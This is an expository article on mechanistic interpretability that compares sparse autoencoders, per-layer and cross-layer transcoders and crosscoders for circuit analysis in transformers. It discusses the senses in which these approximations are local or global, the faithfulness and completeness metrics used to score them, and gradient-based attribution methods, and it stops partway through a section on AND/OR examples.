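# Global and Local Approximation in Circuit Analysis of Transformers

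## Background: what is being approximated, and three meanings of local and global

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's output by tracing the steps inside the network that produced it. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks carry out their computations, and most of it concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are network components or concepts that the network represents, and its edges stand for information flowing between them.

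The usefulness of such a graph depends on its nodes. A transformer's original components are hard to interpret, so researchers often replace them with learned approximations that a person can read. They build these approximations in several ways, calling some local and others global, but they do not always mean the same thing by those terms.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn then adds to the vector at every position. This running sum is called the residual stream.

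A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights, called the attention pattern, to the current and earlier positions, then copies a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

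Write h for the residual stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts up to that point. This is a great convenience for circuit analysis, because one can take a sum apart and ask how much each term contributed to the prediction. It also means that whatever layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20, unless some layer in between writes something that cancels it.

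The nonlinear steps are harder to analyse because attention patterns depend on the content of the residual stream, normalisation divides by the stream's size, and MLP neurons switch on and off. The dispute over local and global approximation is mostly about how to handle the MLPs.

### From neurons to features

Many neurons, the obvious candidates for the nodes of a circuit, are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several things with no evident connection. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind much of the current work on circuits, describes this mismatch between neurons and concepts as a major obstacle to understanding language models.

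The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses small examples to show how this can work. Suppose two features, each either present or absent, share a single number, with the first stored as +1 and the second as −1. A positive number means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both are present once in ten thousand cases.

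Three features fit into a plane in much the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, reading along its own direction gives t, and reading along each of the other two gives −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. But if all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, just as when all three are absent, so the two cases can't be distinguished by any readout.

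So superposition works when features are rare and the reader is nonlinear. In the two-feature example, the best linear reader recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features lie on perpendicular directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, although the directions do not overlap. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a well-supported but unproven hypothesis.

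If concepts lie along directions that span multiple neurons, one can try to learn those directions from data. An activation vector h is the list of numbers that the network holds at some place while it processes a token. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, usually many more than h has dimensions, of which only a few are needed to approximate any given h. In symbols, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the directions and almost all of the z's are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. One half computes the z's from h, the other half adds up the directions weighted by the z's, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h with few nonzero z's. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active and at the tokens it promotes.

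These dictionaries can be very large. Shi and colleagues cite one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million ever become active. The features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not a definitive list of the concepts the network represents. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Some features also remain polysemantic. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for a prompt about Michael Jordan, one of the features they grouped under his name responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

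### Udell's claim

In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell reports that when he used gradients to connect SAE features into circuits in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, the circuits did not explain the model's predictions. He concludes that the local approximations of ordinary SAEs "cannot be strung together into fully explanatory circuits", and that circuit research needs "more global, layer-crossing approximations". His example of success is Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which he thinks found the full algorithm that Claude uses to add two-digit numbers. He attributes that success to "cross-layer-ness".

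The post begins by claiming that circuits "probably" require global approximations and ends with the stronger claim that global approximations are necessary for circuit research in naturalistic transformers, meaning models trained on ordinary text rather than built as toys. Either claim would matter in practice, because CLTs take a lot of compute and SAEs already exist for many models.

The claim is hard to test as it stands, though, because it contrasts a local method with a global one, and the two methods differ in more than one sense of "local" and "global".

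### Describing activations or imitating functions

An SAE describes the model's state at one place in the network. Its input and target are the same vector. Udell calls SAE circuits local because they consist of approximations to what the model represents at various points of its computation.

A transcoder approximates the function an MLP computes, rather than a vector as an SAE does. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, again through a wide layer of sparse features. The per-layer transcoder (PLT) does this for one MLP at a time.

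The difference matters when drawing an edge between features. If one SAE finds feature A just before an MLP and another finds feature B just after it, the original MLP, with its polysemantic neurons, still lies between them. How much A contributes to B then depends on which neurons are active, which depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with features that read from the MLP's input and write to its output. Ameisen and colleagues prefer transcoders for circuit analysis for this reason, since SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations".

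The gain comes with a risk that SAEs do not have in the same form. An SAE circuit passes through the network's own MLPs, however opaque they are, while a transcoder replaces the MLP and may produce the right output by a different computation. As Shi and colleagues point out, a connection computed from a transcoder's weights describes the transcoder, and it describes the network only to the extent that the transcoder matches the MLP. There is no known bound on how much error in that match carries over to the connection.

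### One layer or many

The other contrast in Udell's claim concerns layers. An SAE or a PLT covers one layer, so a network with 18 layers needs 18 of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons why using a separate one for each layer can make circuits worse.

One of them is persistence. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so every later SAE finds the same feature again. Lindsey and colleagues imagine a network in which features 1 and 2 are present over five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present in the last three of those layers. Per-layer SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal dictionary that spans the layers needs three. Many of the arrows between the 13 features represent only a feature causing itself one layer later.

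Their other reason is cross-layer superposition. Each MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring MLPs can act almost like parallel branches of a single wider one. A network with more layers than a computation has steps may well spread one step over several layers. A dictionary fitted to a single layer would then capture only part of the feature.

Their remedy is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers. In the basic version, a feature has one activation, computed from all the layers together, and a separate direction for each layer it helps to rebuild. It counts as one feature because it is active on the same inputs at every layer, even though its directions may differ. In practice, Lindsey and colleagues saw the directions drift considerably from layer to layer.

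Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had lower loss, which suggests a good deal of repetition across layers. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss. Many of its features also strengthened and faded gradually across layers. This could reflect cross-layer superposition or, equally well, one layer creating a feature and the following layers amplifying it. They leave the question open.

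A dictionary that covers many layers need not contain features that depend on many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders*, using crosscoders on eight layers from each of four models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. They removed one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input and recorded how much each feature's activation changed. They then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one, which gives 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. The average was about 2. The same ratio computed from the sizes of the output directions, much like the measure used in earlier work, was above 7. Features that depended on few layers tended to detect surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on more layers picked out concepts such as US states. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the average from the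 layer-removal test by hiding random layers during training and tying the layers' weights together.

This is a warning about the word "cross-layer" more than a verdict on CLTs. The test concerns the layers a feature reads, and a CLT feature reads only one layer by design. It spans layers in what it writes, contributing to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. Lindsey and colleagues class the CLT as the strictly causal member of the crosscoder family, because its features only predict what is computed after the point they read from. They also describe a weakly causal variant, which reads the stream at one layer and reconstructs it at that layer and all later ones. That variant partly describes activations and partly predicts them, so the line between describing activations and imitating functions is not perfectly sharp.

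The four main tools nevertheless fall neatly into a table, with "crosscoder" standing for the basic version.

| | One layer at a time | Many layers together |
|---|---|---|
| **Describes activations** | SAE | Crosscoder |
| **Imitates what the MLPs compute** | PLT | CLT |

SAE circuits and CLT circuits differ both in what the tool approximates and in how many layers it covers, so comparing them cannot show which of these causes a difference in results. Udell attributes the difference to the layers, but his evidence equally supports attributing it to the switch from describing activations to imitating functions, which a PLT makes without crossing any layers. Comparing SAEs with PLTs would isolate that switch, and comparing PLTs with CLTs would isolate the effect of the layers.

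Another difficulty with his comparison is that the SAE circuits come from GPT-2-small and the addition circuit from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far more capable model. Ameisen and colleagues, who made the CLT circuits, prefer CLTs because they produce simpler graphs, but they write that the same procedure also yields useful insights with PLTs or even plain neurons.

### One input or all inputs

In mathematics, "local" usually has a different meaning. A local approximation is one that holds near a point. The standard example is the derivative of a function, which gives the effect of a very small change from that point. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is −0.1, its output and derivative are both 0, so the input has no influence as measured by the gradient. Yet raising the input by 0.3 would raise the output to 0.2. When a method uses gradients to link SAE features, its edges are local in this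 sense, because they describe the network near one input and may change on the next.

The CLT is global in this sense because it is trained on a broad range of text, but the circuits found with it are local. Ameisen and colleagues used about 16 billion tokens to train the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLT can replace the MLPs, and the resulting replacement model can run on any prompt, but it makes errors that grow from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original network on that prompt, and add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away.

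The circuit Ameisen and colleagues publish, called an attribution graph, is a graph of this local model. Although a CLT learns from billions of tokens, its attribution graph holds for only one prompt. They write that the ideal has interpretable edges "which are globally valid", and that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

An explanation can also fall between local and global. Barez and colleagues distinguish query-level circuits, which explain the answer to a single prompt, from task-level circuits, which explain a behaviour over a set of prompts, such as picking the right name in sentences of a certain form. A task-level circuit averages over many inputs, so it applies more broadly than a gradient at one of them, but it may not hold for prompts outside the task.

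With transcoders, part of the connection between two features is the same for every input. This part runs straight through the residual stream, and its weight depends only on the transcoder, so one can read it off without choosing a prompt. But these weights are subject to interference. Millions of features share the stream, and two that are never active together on real text can still have a large weight between them that has no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues found the weights hard to interpret in general, but had more success within two-digit addition, where features for "6 + 9" and for "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5, whatever the particular sum.

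In this sense of local and global, SAE circuits and CLT circuits are more alike than Udell's contrast suggests. SAEs and CLTs both learn from a large body of text, and both methods normally produce a graph for a single prompt. They differ mainly in how their edges depend on the input. An SAE edge that crosses an MLP depends on the state of that MLP's neurons, so the whole edge depends on the input. In a CLT edge, the part that runs directly through the residual stream is a fixed weight multiplied by the source feature's activation, and only the activation changes with the prompt.

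## What a faithful explanation of an algorithm requires

CLT circuits and SAE circuits both describe a simplified substitute for the network. SAE circuits, for instance, keep a small set of features and drop the rest. Either kind of circuit is informative about the original network only as far as the substitute resembles it, and the two may be alike in some ways but not in others. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many different algorithms can sort a list, and one cannot tell from the sorted list which of them was used.

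One can ask for agreement at four levels, each usually harder to reach than the one before:

1. Output match: the substitute gives the same final predictions.
2. Activation match: it also produces the same vectors inside the network, for example after every MLP.
3. Perturbation match: if someone changes something inside both models, both respond in the same way.
4. Step match: the substitute reaches its results through the same intermediate quantities, in the same order.

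Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of perturbation match "mechanistic faithfulness". They treat it as a test of whether the two models use the same mechanisms, but using the same mechanisms is closer to step match.

### How a substitute can pass one test and fail the next

Two different sorting algorithms have output match but not activation match, because their memories hold different contents partway through. Olah suspects that if their memories had to match after every step, they would have to be the same algorithm. Transcoders are under a similar constraint because they must reproduce the output of every MLP, not just the final prediction, using only one layer of features for each.

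An explanation can meet this constraint and still be wrong. In Olah's example, a layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). He trains a transcoder to imitate this layer on data that often repeats one input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. Because training favours using few features, the transcoder learns one feature that recognises the repeated input and produces the whole answer, although the original layer treats that input like any other.

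The transcoder and the original layer respond differently to a small change in the input. Considering only the first three entries, if the memorising feature writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of them, the transcoder correctly gives (1, 1, 1) for the input (1, 1, 1). When x₁ is lowered to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder therefore has activation match on the repeated input but fails at perturbation match.

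*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a testbed with known true features, is more optimistic about transcoders. It argues that an SAE can reach low error with features that are "geometrically convenient but mechanistically unfaithful", but that a transcoder can't, because it must reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the input distribution. This argument claims too much, since Olah's transcoder reproduces the behaviour on its training data and is still unfaithful.

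Perturbation match does not guarantee step match either, at least if one perturbs only the input. The absolute value of x also equals 2·ReLU(x) − x. This formula agrees with the original for every x, so changing x cannot reveal a difference between them. But the original has a neuron that becomes active on negative numbers. Switching it off would make the original return 0 for −3, while the new formula has no corresponding neuron to switch off.

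Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which the two reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph for the same prompt merges the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1 and no longer shows this interaction. If the model does work the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful here. But the PLT is also a substitute, so comparing the two graphs can't show whether the model works that way.

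### Comparing outputs and activations

*How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, a post about circuits in small networks, defines output match strictly. It calls part of a network "observationally faithful" over a set of inputs if that part produces the same output as the full network on every input in the set. Nobody can check a language model on every text, so researchers measure how close the part's predictions are to the full model's on a sample of prompts.

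The crudest measure is top-1 agreement, the fraction of prompts on which both models have the same most likely next token. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If the original gives token t the probability P(t) and the substitute gives it Q(t), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)),

with the sum running over the tokens. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they part. Say the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the substitute gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Top-1 agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

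Output match is the weakest of the four levels, and a replacement model can reach it without containing the circuit that the original uses. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement model agreed with the smallest of four language models on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that poor transcoders cannot be why one type of circuit was missing at that size. High output agreement alone is not enough to rule out poor transcoders.

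For activations, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If y is the true output of an MLP, ŷ the transcoder's prediction and ȳ the average output over the data, then

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²,

where E stands for the average over tokens. A perfect prediction gives 0. Always guessing the average gives 1, and it is possible to do worse than that. Some papers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − FVU.

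FVU counts every error in a substitute's output vector, even in parts that later layers don't use, while KL divergence counts only errors that affect the model's output. The two measures can therefore rank substitutes differently. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a replacement model made from each MLP's own most active neurons, plus a small learned correction, had lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. They infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

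### Scoring a circuit by removing everything else

A circuit is usually a small part of a larger graph, so one natural test is to disable everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the source of the method that Udell replicated, choose a number m that captures the behaviour, such as the difference in log probability between a correct and an incorrect verb form. The faithfulness of a circuit C is then

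(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the value for the full model, m(C) the value with every node outside the circuit disabled, and m(∅) the value with all nodes disabled. If these are 3, 2.5 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8. Marks and colleagues disable a node by mean ablation, which replaces the node's value with its average over the dataset.

They compute the same ratio for everything outside the circuit and call it completeness. A good circuit has faithfulness near 1 and leaves a remainder that scores near 0, because a high score for the remainder would mean that the circuit had missed a second route to the same answer. (Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, described below.)

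The ratio looks like a property of the circuit, but it also depends on how one disables the rest. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used quite the same procedure. They then took the best-known circuit in the literature, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" in GPT-2, and scored it in several ways. The score was the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. (A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before turning these numbers into probabilities.)

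The original study reported a faithfulness score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections between components rather than whole components, the score rose substantially. Using values from a different prompt instead of averages lowered it. Disabling components at every token position, instead of only the positions the circuit left out, also lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and some gave scores below zero.

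A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%, while averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 125%. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score but fit few of the individual prompts.

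Even when the true algorithm is known, the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used to define it. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections gives an attention head only the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the value from another input does no harm, because positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore seems to belong in the circuit under the first ablation but not under the second. Earlier researchers had counted it as part of the correct circuit and found that three automatic search methods failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

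The best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation used. In the sentence-completion case, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes the model predict a name. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to explain which name the model predicts. Both are reasonable things to study, but scores from the two ablations are not comparable, which limits how well published numbers can rank SAE circuits against transcoder circuits.

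### Counting what the features miss

Attribution graphs need measures other than output match and activation match. On its own prompt, a local replacement model matches the original model's outputs and activations by construction, because it adds back all of the CLT's errors. Even a very poor CLT would pass, with most of the computation in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement and completeness scores measure how much of the graph depends on those nodes.

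They start by taking the absolute size of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these edges, the total strength of all the paths between any two nodes, direct or indirect, is an entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. Input tokens and error nodes have no edges coming in, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes back to tokens. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's direct input that does not come from an error node, and averages this over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

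Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each link supplies 80% of the next node's input while an error node supplies the other 20%. The completeness score is 0.8, and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If the two features are merged into one and the error at each remaining step is still 20%, completeness stays at 0.8 but the replacement score rises to 0.64. Graphs with shorter paths therefore get higher replacement scores even when the error at each step is the same. CLTs are designed to shorten paths, so part of any advantage they have on this score could come from path length alone.

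Neither score can detect a feature that matches the model's output but computes it differently. In Olah's example, the transcoder that memorised an input would leave no error on that input, and both scores would count its memorising feature as fully explained.

The scores can also get worse as the other measures improve. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a review of circuit research by five organisations, in which one team trained GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions more accurate. KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

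### Comparing responses to small changes

Shabalin and Piotrowski use a measure that gets closer to mechanism. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the MLP's table J and the transcoder's table K at the same input:

alignment = Σ JᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / (‖J‖‖K‖),

where the sum runs over all entries and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are the same up to overall scale, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

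In the absolute-value example, each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, so the layer's table for the first three entries at (1, 1, 1) has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the memorising transcoder, every output depends on all three inputs, and the table is all ones. The alignment between the two tables is 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, even though the transcoder's output at this point is exactly right.

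Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that this covers only first-order effects, so, like gradients, it misses neurons that are just short of switching on. Testing larger changes requires perturbing both models and comparing the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found reasonable agreement one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

There is also no obvious score to aim for. Olah expects a good transcoder to fall somewhat short of perfectly matching the model's Jacobian. If the model spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one large effect for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. He regards the small effects as a by-product of superposition and sees no reason for an explanation to include them.

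### A trace or an algorithm

These measures all concern whether a circuit is true of the network. David Udell's complaint in *Not Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes* is partly about understanding. He had expected SAE researchers to be sharing pseudocode (a plain outline of a program) for pieces of model behaviour. In a published SAE circuit, he found the features relevant and suggestive, but the edges between them did not add to his understanding. His test is to walk back through the graph from the output and check that "each node and edge adds to the story". He thinks that if the last features before the output do not account for the prediction, nothing further back can fix the explanation.

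An explanation must be legible, which can conflict with faithfulness. The complete network is a perfectly faithful circuit for anything it does, but it explains nothing. By contrast, Marks and colleagues kept one circuit for subject-verb agreement to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and its faithfulness was 0.21.

Pseudocode is normally general as well as legible. A program for addition works on any two numbers, while a record of one run shows only how it added one pair. The review by Lindsey and colleagues calls attribution graphs "execution traces" in this sense, because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y. Udell set out to explain individual forward passes, so a legible trace would meet his stated aim, but it would not be a "full cognitive algorithm", the term he uses for Anthropic's result on addition.

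Ameisen and colleagues want globally interpretable units connected by globally valid edges. Their graphs lack such edges, and the units are a problem too. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs tended to have narrower features. Anyone assembling a general procedure from many traces therefore has to decide which of the differing features play the same part, which Ameisen and colleagues do by hand.

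Researchers came closest to a general account with addition, where they could examine features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found a set of heuristics working in parallel rather than "a coherent procedural program". If that is accurate, no tool will recover neat pseudocode for addition, because the model has none. But the tool may also have affected the result. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues cite separate evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, and note that attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. Transcoder training preserves information but not geometry, so a transcoder could get every sum right and still break up the structure that the model relies on.

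### Whether a mismatch matters if the outputs agree

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean network to show that a cross-layer transcoder can match behaviour while turning a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in itself. Some care about unfaithfulness only to the extent that it makes a circuit mispredict the model's behaviour on new kinds of input, and they would check for this by running the substitute on such inputs.

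Others reply that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different. Repeated addition and long multiplication, for example, give the same product for any two whole numbers, but an explanation that attributes one method to a network that uses the other is wrong about how the network works.

For many purposes, the first group is right that prediction is what matters. Olah worries about unfaithful transcoders largely because a different mechanism may generalise differently outside the training data. But people also use circuits to predict what will happen if they edit a model, and the two kinds of multiplication respond differently to edits. Corrupting the stored multiplication table breaks the school method but doesn't affect repeated addition. Nobody can test a language model on every input either, so knowing the steps is one of the few grounds for trusting a prediction about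 untested inputs.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw on the philosophy of science to conclude that a circuit traced through a substitute such as a CLT explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful. Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about transcoder weights. Šekrst and Geld compare the CLT to a model organism in biology, which researchers study in place of the species they care about because they assume the two are similar, though they seldom test this. Two mechanisms that always give the same output will score as equally faithful on a behavioural test, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

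Šekrst and Geld describe output match as the criterion for a faithful cross-layer transcoder. This understates the standard of Ameisen and colleagues, who define faithfulness by perturbation. Šekrst and Geld do give credit for interventions on the original model. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. A badly wrong substitute model would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld think these interventions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the features the researchers swapped still belonged to the transcoder.

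## How circuits are computed from sparse autoencoders

Marks and colleagues compute SAE circuits on the original network. They train SAEs on its internal vectors, rewrite each vector as a sum of features, and use derivatives to estimate how the features affect one another and the output. This takes little compute because a single backward pass (the procedure that also computes gradients for training) yields the derivatives for every feature at once.

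### Training the autoencoders

Given an activation vector x, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), and then x̂ = Vf + b.

The list f holds the activations of all the features, most of them zero. Each row w of the encoder matrix W detects one feature, and the matching column v of the decoder matrix V is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

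‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the length of the error. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The loss uses the sum of activations instead. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of this loss that squares the first term.

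Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They trained one on the token embeddings and three on each layer, for the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream as it leaves the layer. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input has dimensions and was trained on about 2 billion tokens. Many features die during training, meaning they stop activating, so every 25,000 steps the researchers reset those that had not activated in the last 12,500. The SAEs explain between 83% and 99% of the variance in their inputs. Their L0, the average number of features active per token, ranges from 3 for the embeddings to 215 for one of the attention outputs. For a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used SAEs that others had published.

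### Writing the features into the network

Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is the error term, ε = x − x̂. Marks and colleagues replace x inside the running network with

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

This sum equals x, so the network's output does not change. But the features are now variables in the computation, so one can ask what would happen if one of them had a different value. The error term is also a node of the circuit. It is a single node with as many dimensions as x, so it can have a large influence that nobody can interpret.

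Marks and colleagues treat ε as a constant when taking the derivatives. Otherwise, since ε is x minus x̂, strengthening a feature would change x̂ and ε by equal and opposite amounts. The two changes would cancel, making every derivative zero. With ε held constant, each derivative gives the effect of strengthening a feature while the unexplained part of x stays the same.

### Estimating the effect of each feature

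The method usually starts from a pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input), and a number m to be explained, here log P("are") − log P("is"). A feature has activation a on the clean input and a′ on the patch input. Activation patching measures the feature's effect exactly by running the network on the clean input with this one feature set to a′ and recording how much m changes.

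It takes a separate run for each feature. The L0 figures for the 19 SAEs add up to roughly 1,900 active features per token, so a ten-token sentence would need about 19,000 runs, and that leaves out features active only on the patch input. Nanda (2022), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut, which is to assume that m responds to each activation in a straight line:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a),

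with the derivative taken on the clean input. Two forward runs supply all the activations and one backward pass supplies all the derivatives, however many features there are.

What counts as an effect depends on the choice of inputs. A feature that is equally active on both inputs gets a score of zero, because a′ − a is zero, even if the model could not form the sentence without it. With "teacher" and "teachers", the circuit can explain how the model distinguishes singular from plural, but not how it predicts that a verb comes next. If there is only one input, Marks and colleagues set a′ to zero, and the estimate becomes the gradient times the activation, with the sign reversed. David Udell used the gradient times the activation in his replication on single prompts, with the model's prediction loss as m.

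A straight line is a poor guide if the response bends between a and a′. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced to explain a network's output by its inputs, averages the derivative along the whole way from a baseline to the actual value:

effect ≈ (average of ∂m/∂a between a and a′) × (a′ − a).

Marks and colleagues average over ten evenly spaced points. This takes more than ten times as much computation, because they cannot process two nodes in parallel if one is downstream of the other, so the computation also grows with the network's depth.

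In a comparison with exact patching on 30 inputs, attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate in both places, and the published circuits use it.

To choose the circuit's nodes, Marks and colleagues average each feature's estimated effect over the dataset and keep the feature if the absolute value of that average exceeds a threshold. Because they take the absolute value after averaging, they leave out a feature that raises m on half the examples and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. If all the examples follow one template, they count the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. Otherwise, they sum its effects over all positions. There is no principled value for the threshold, and they set it by hand.

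### Reading the numbers: AND and OR

A case with two inputs makes it easier to see what the estimates mean. Let x₁ and x₂ be features that are each 0 or 1, and let them feed a single neuron,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The neuron is active only if both features are, so it computes AND. The function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 if at least one feature is active, so it computes OR. Both functions equal 1 at (1, 1), but the estimates differ.

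| At the input (1, 1) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, for each feature | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), for each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in y after removing one feature | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in y after removing both features | 1 | 1 |

For AND, gradient times activation correctly predicts that removing either feature reduces the output y from 1 to 0. But the two scores add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of the output. They also don't distinguish AND from the plain sum x₁ + x₂ − 1, without any ReLU, which has the same gradients at this point but falls to −1 rather than 0 when both features are removed.

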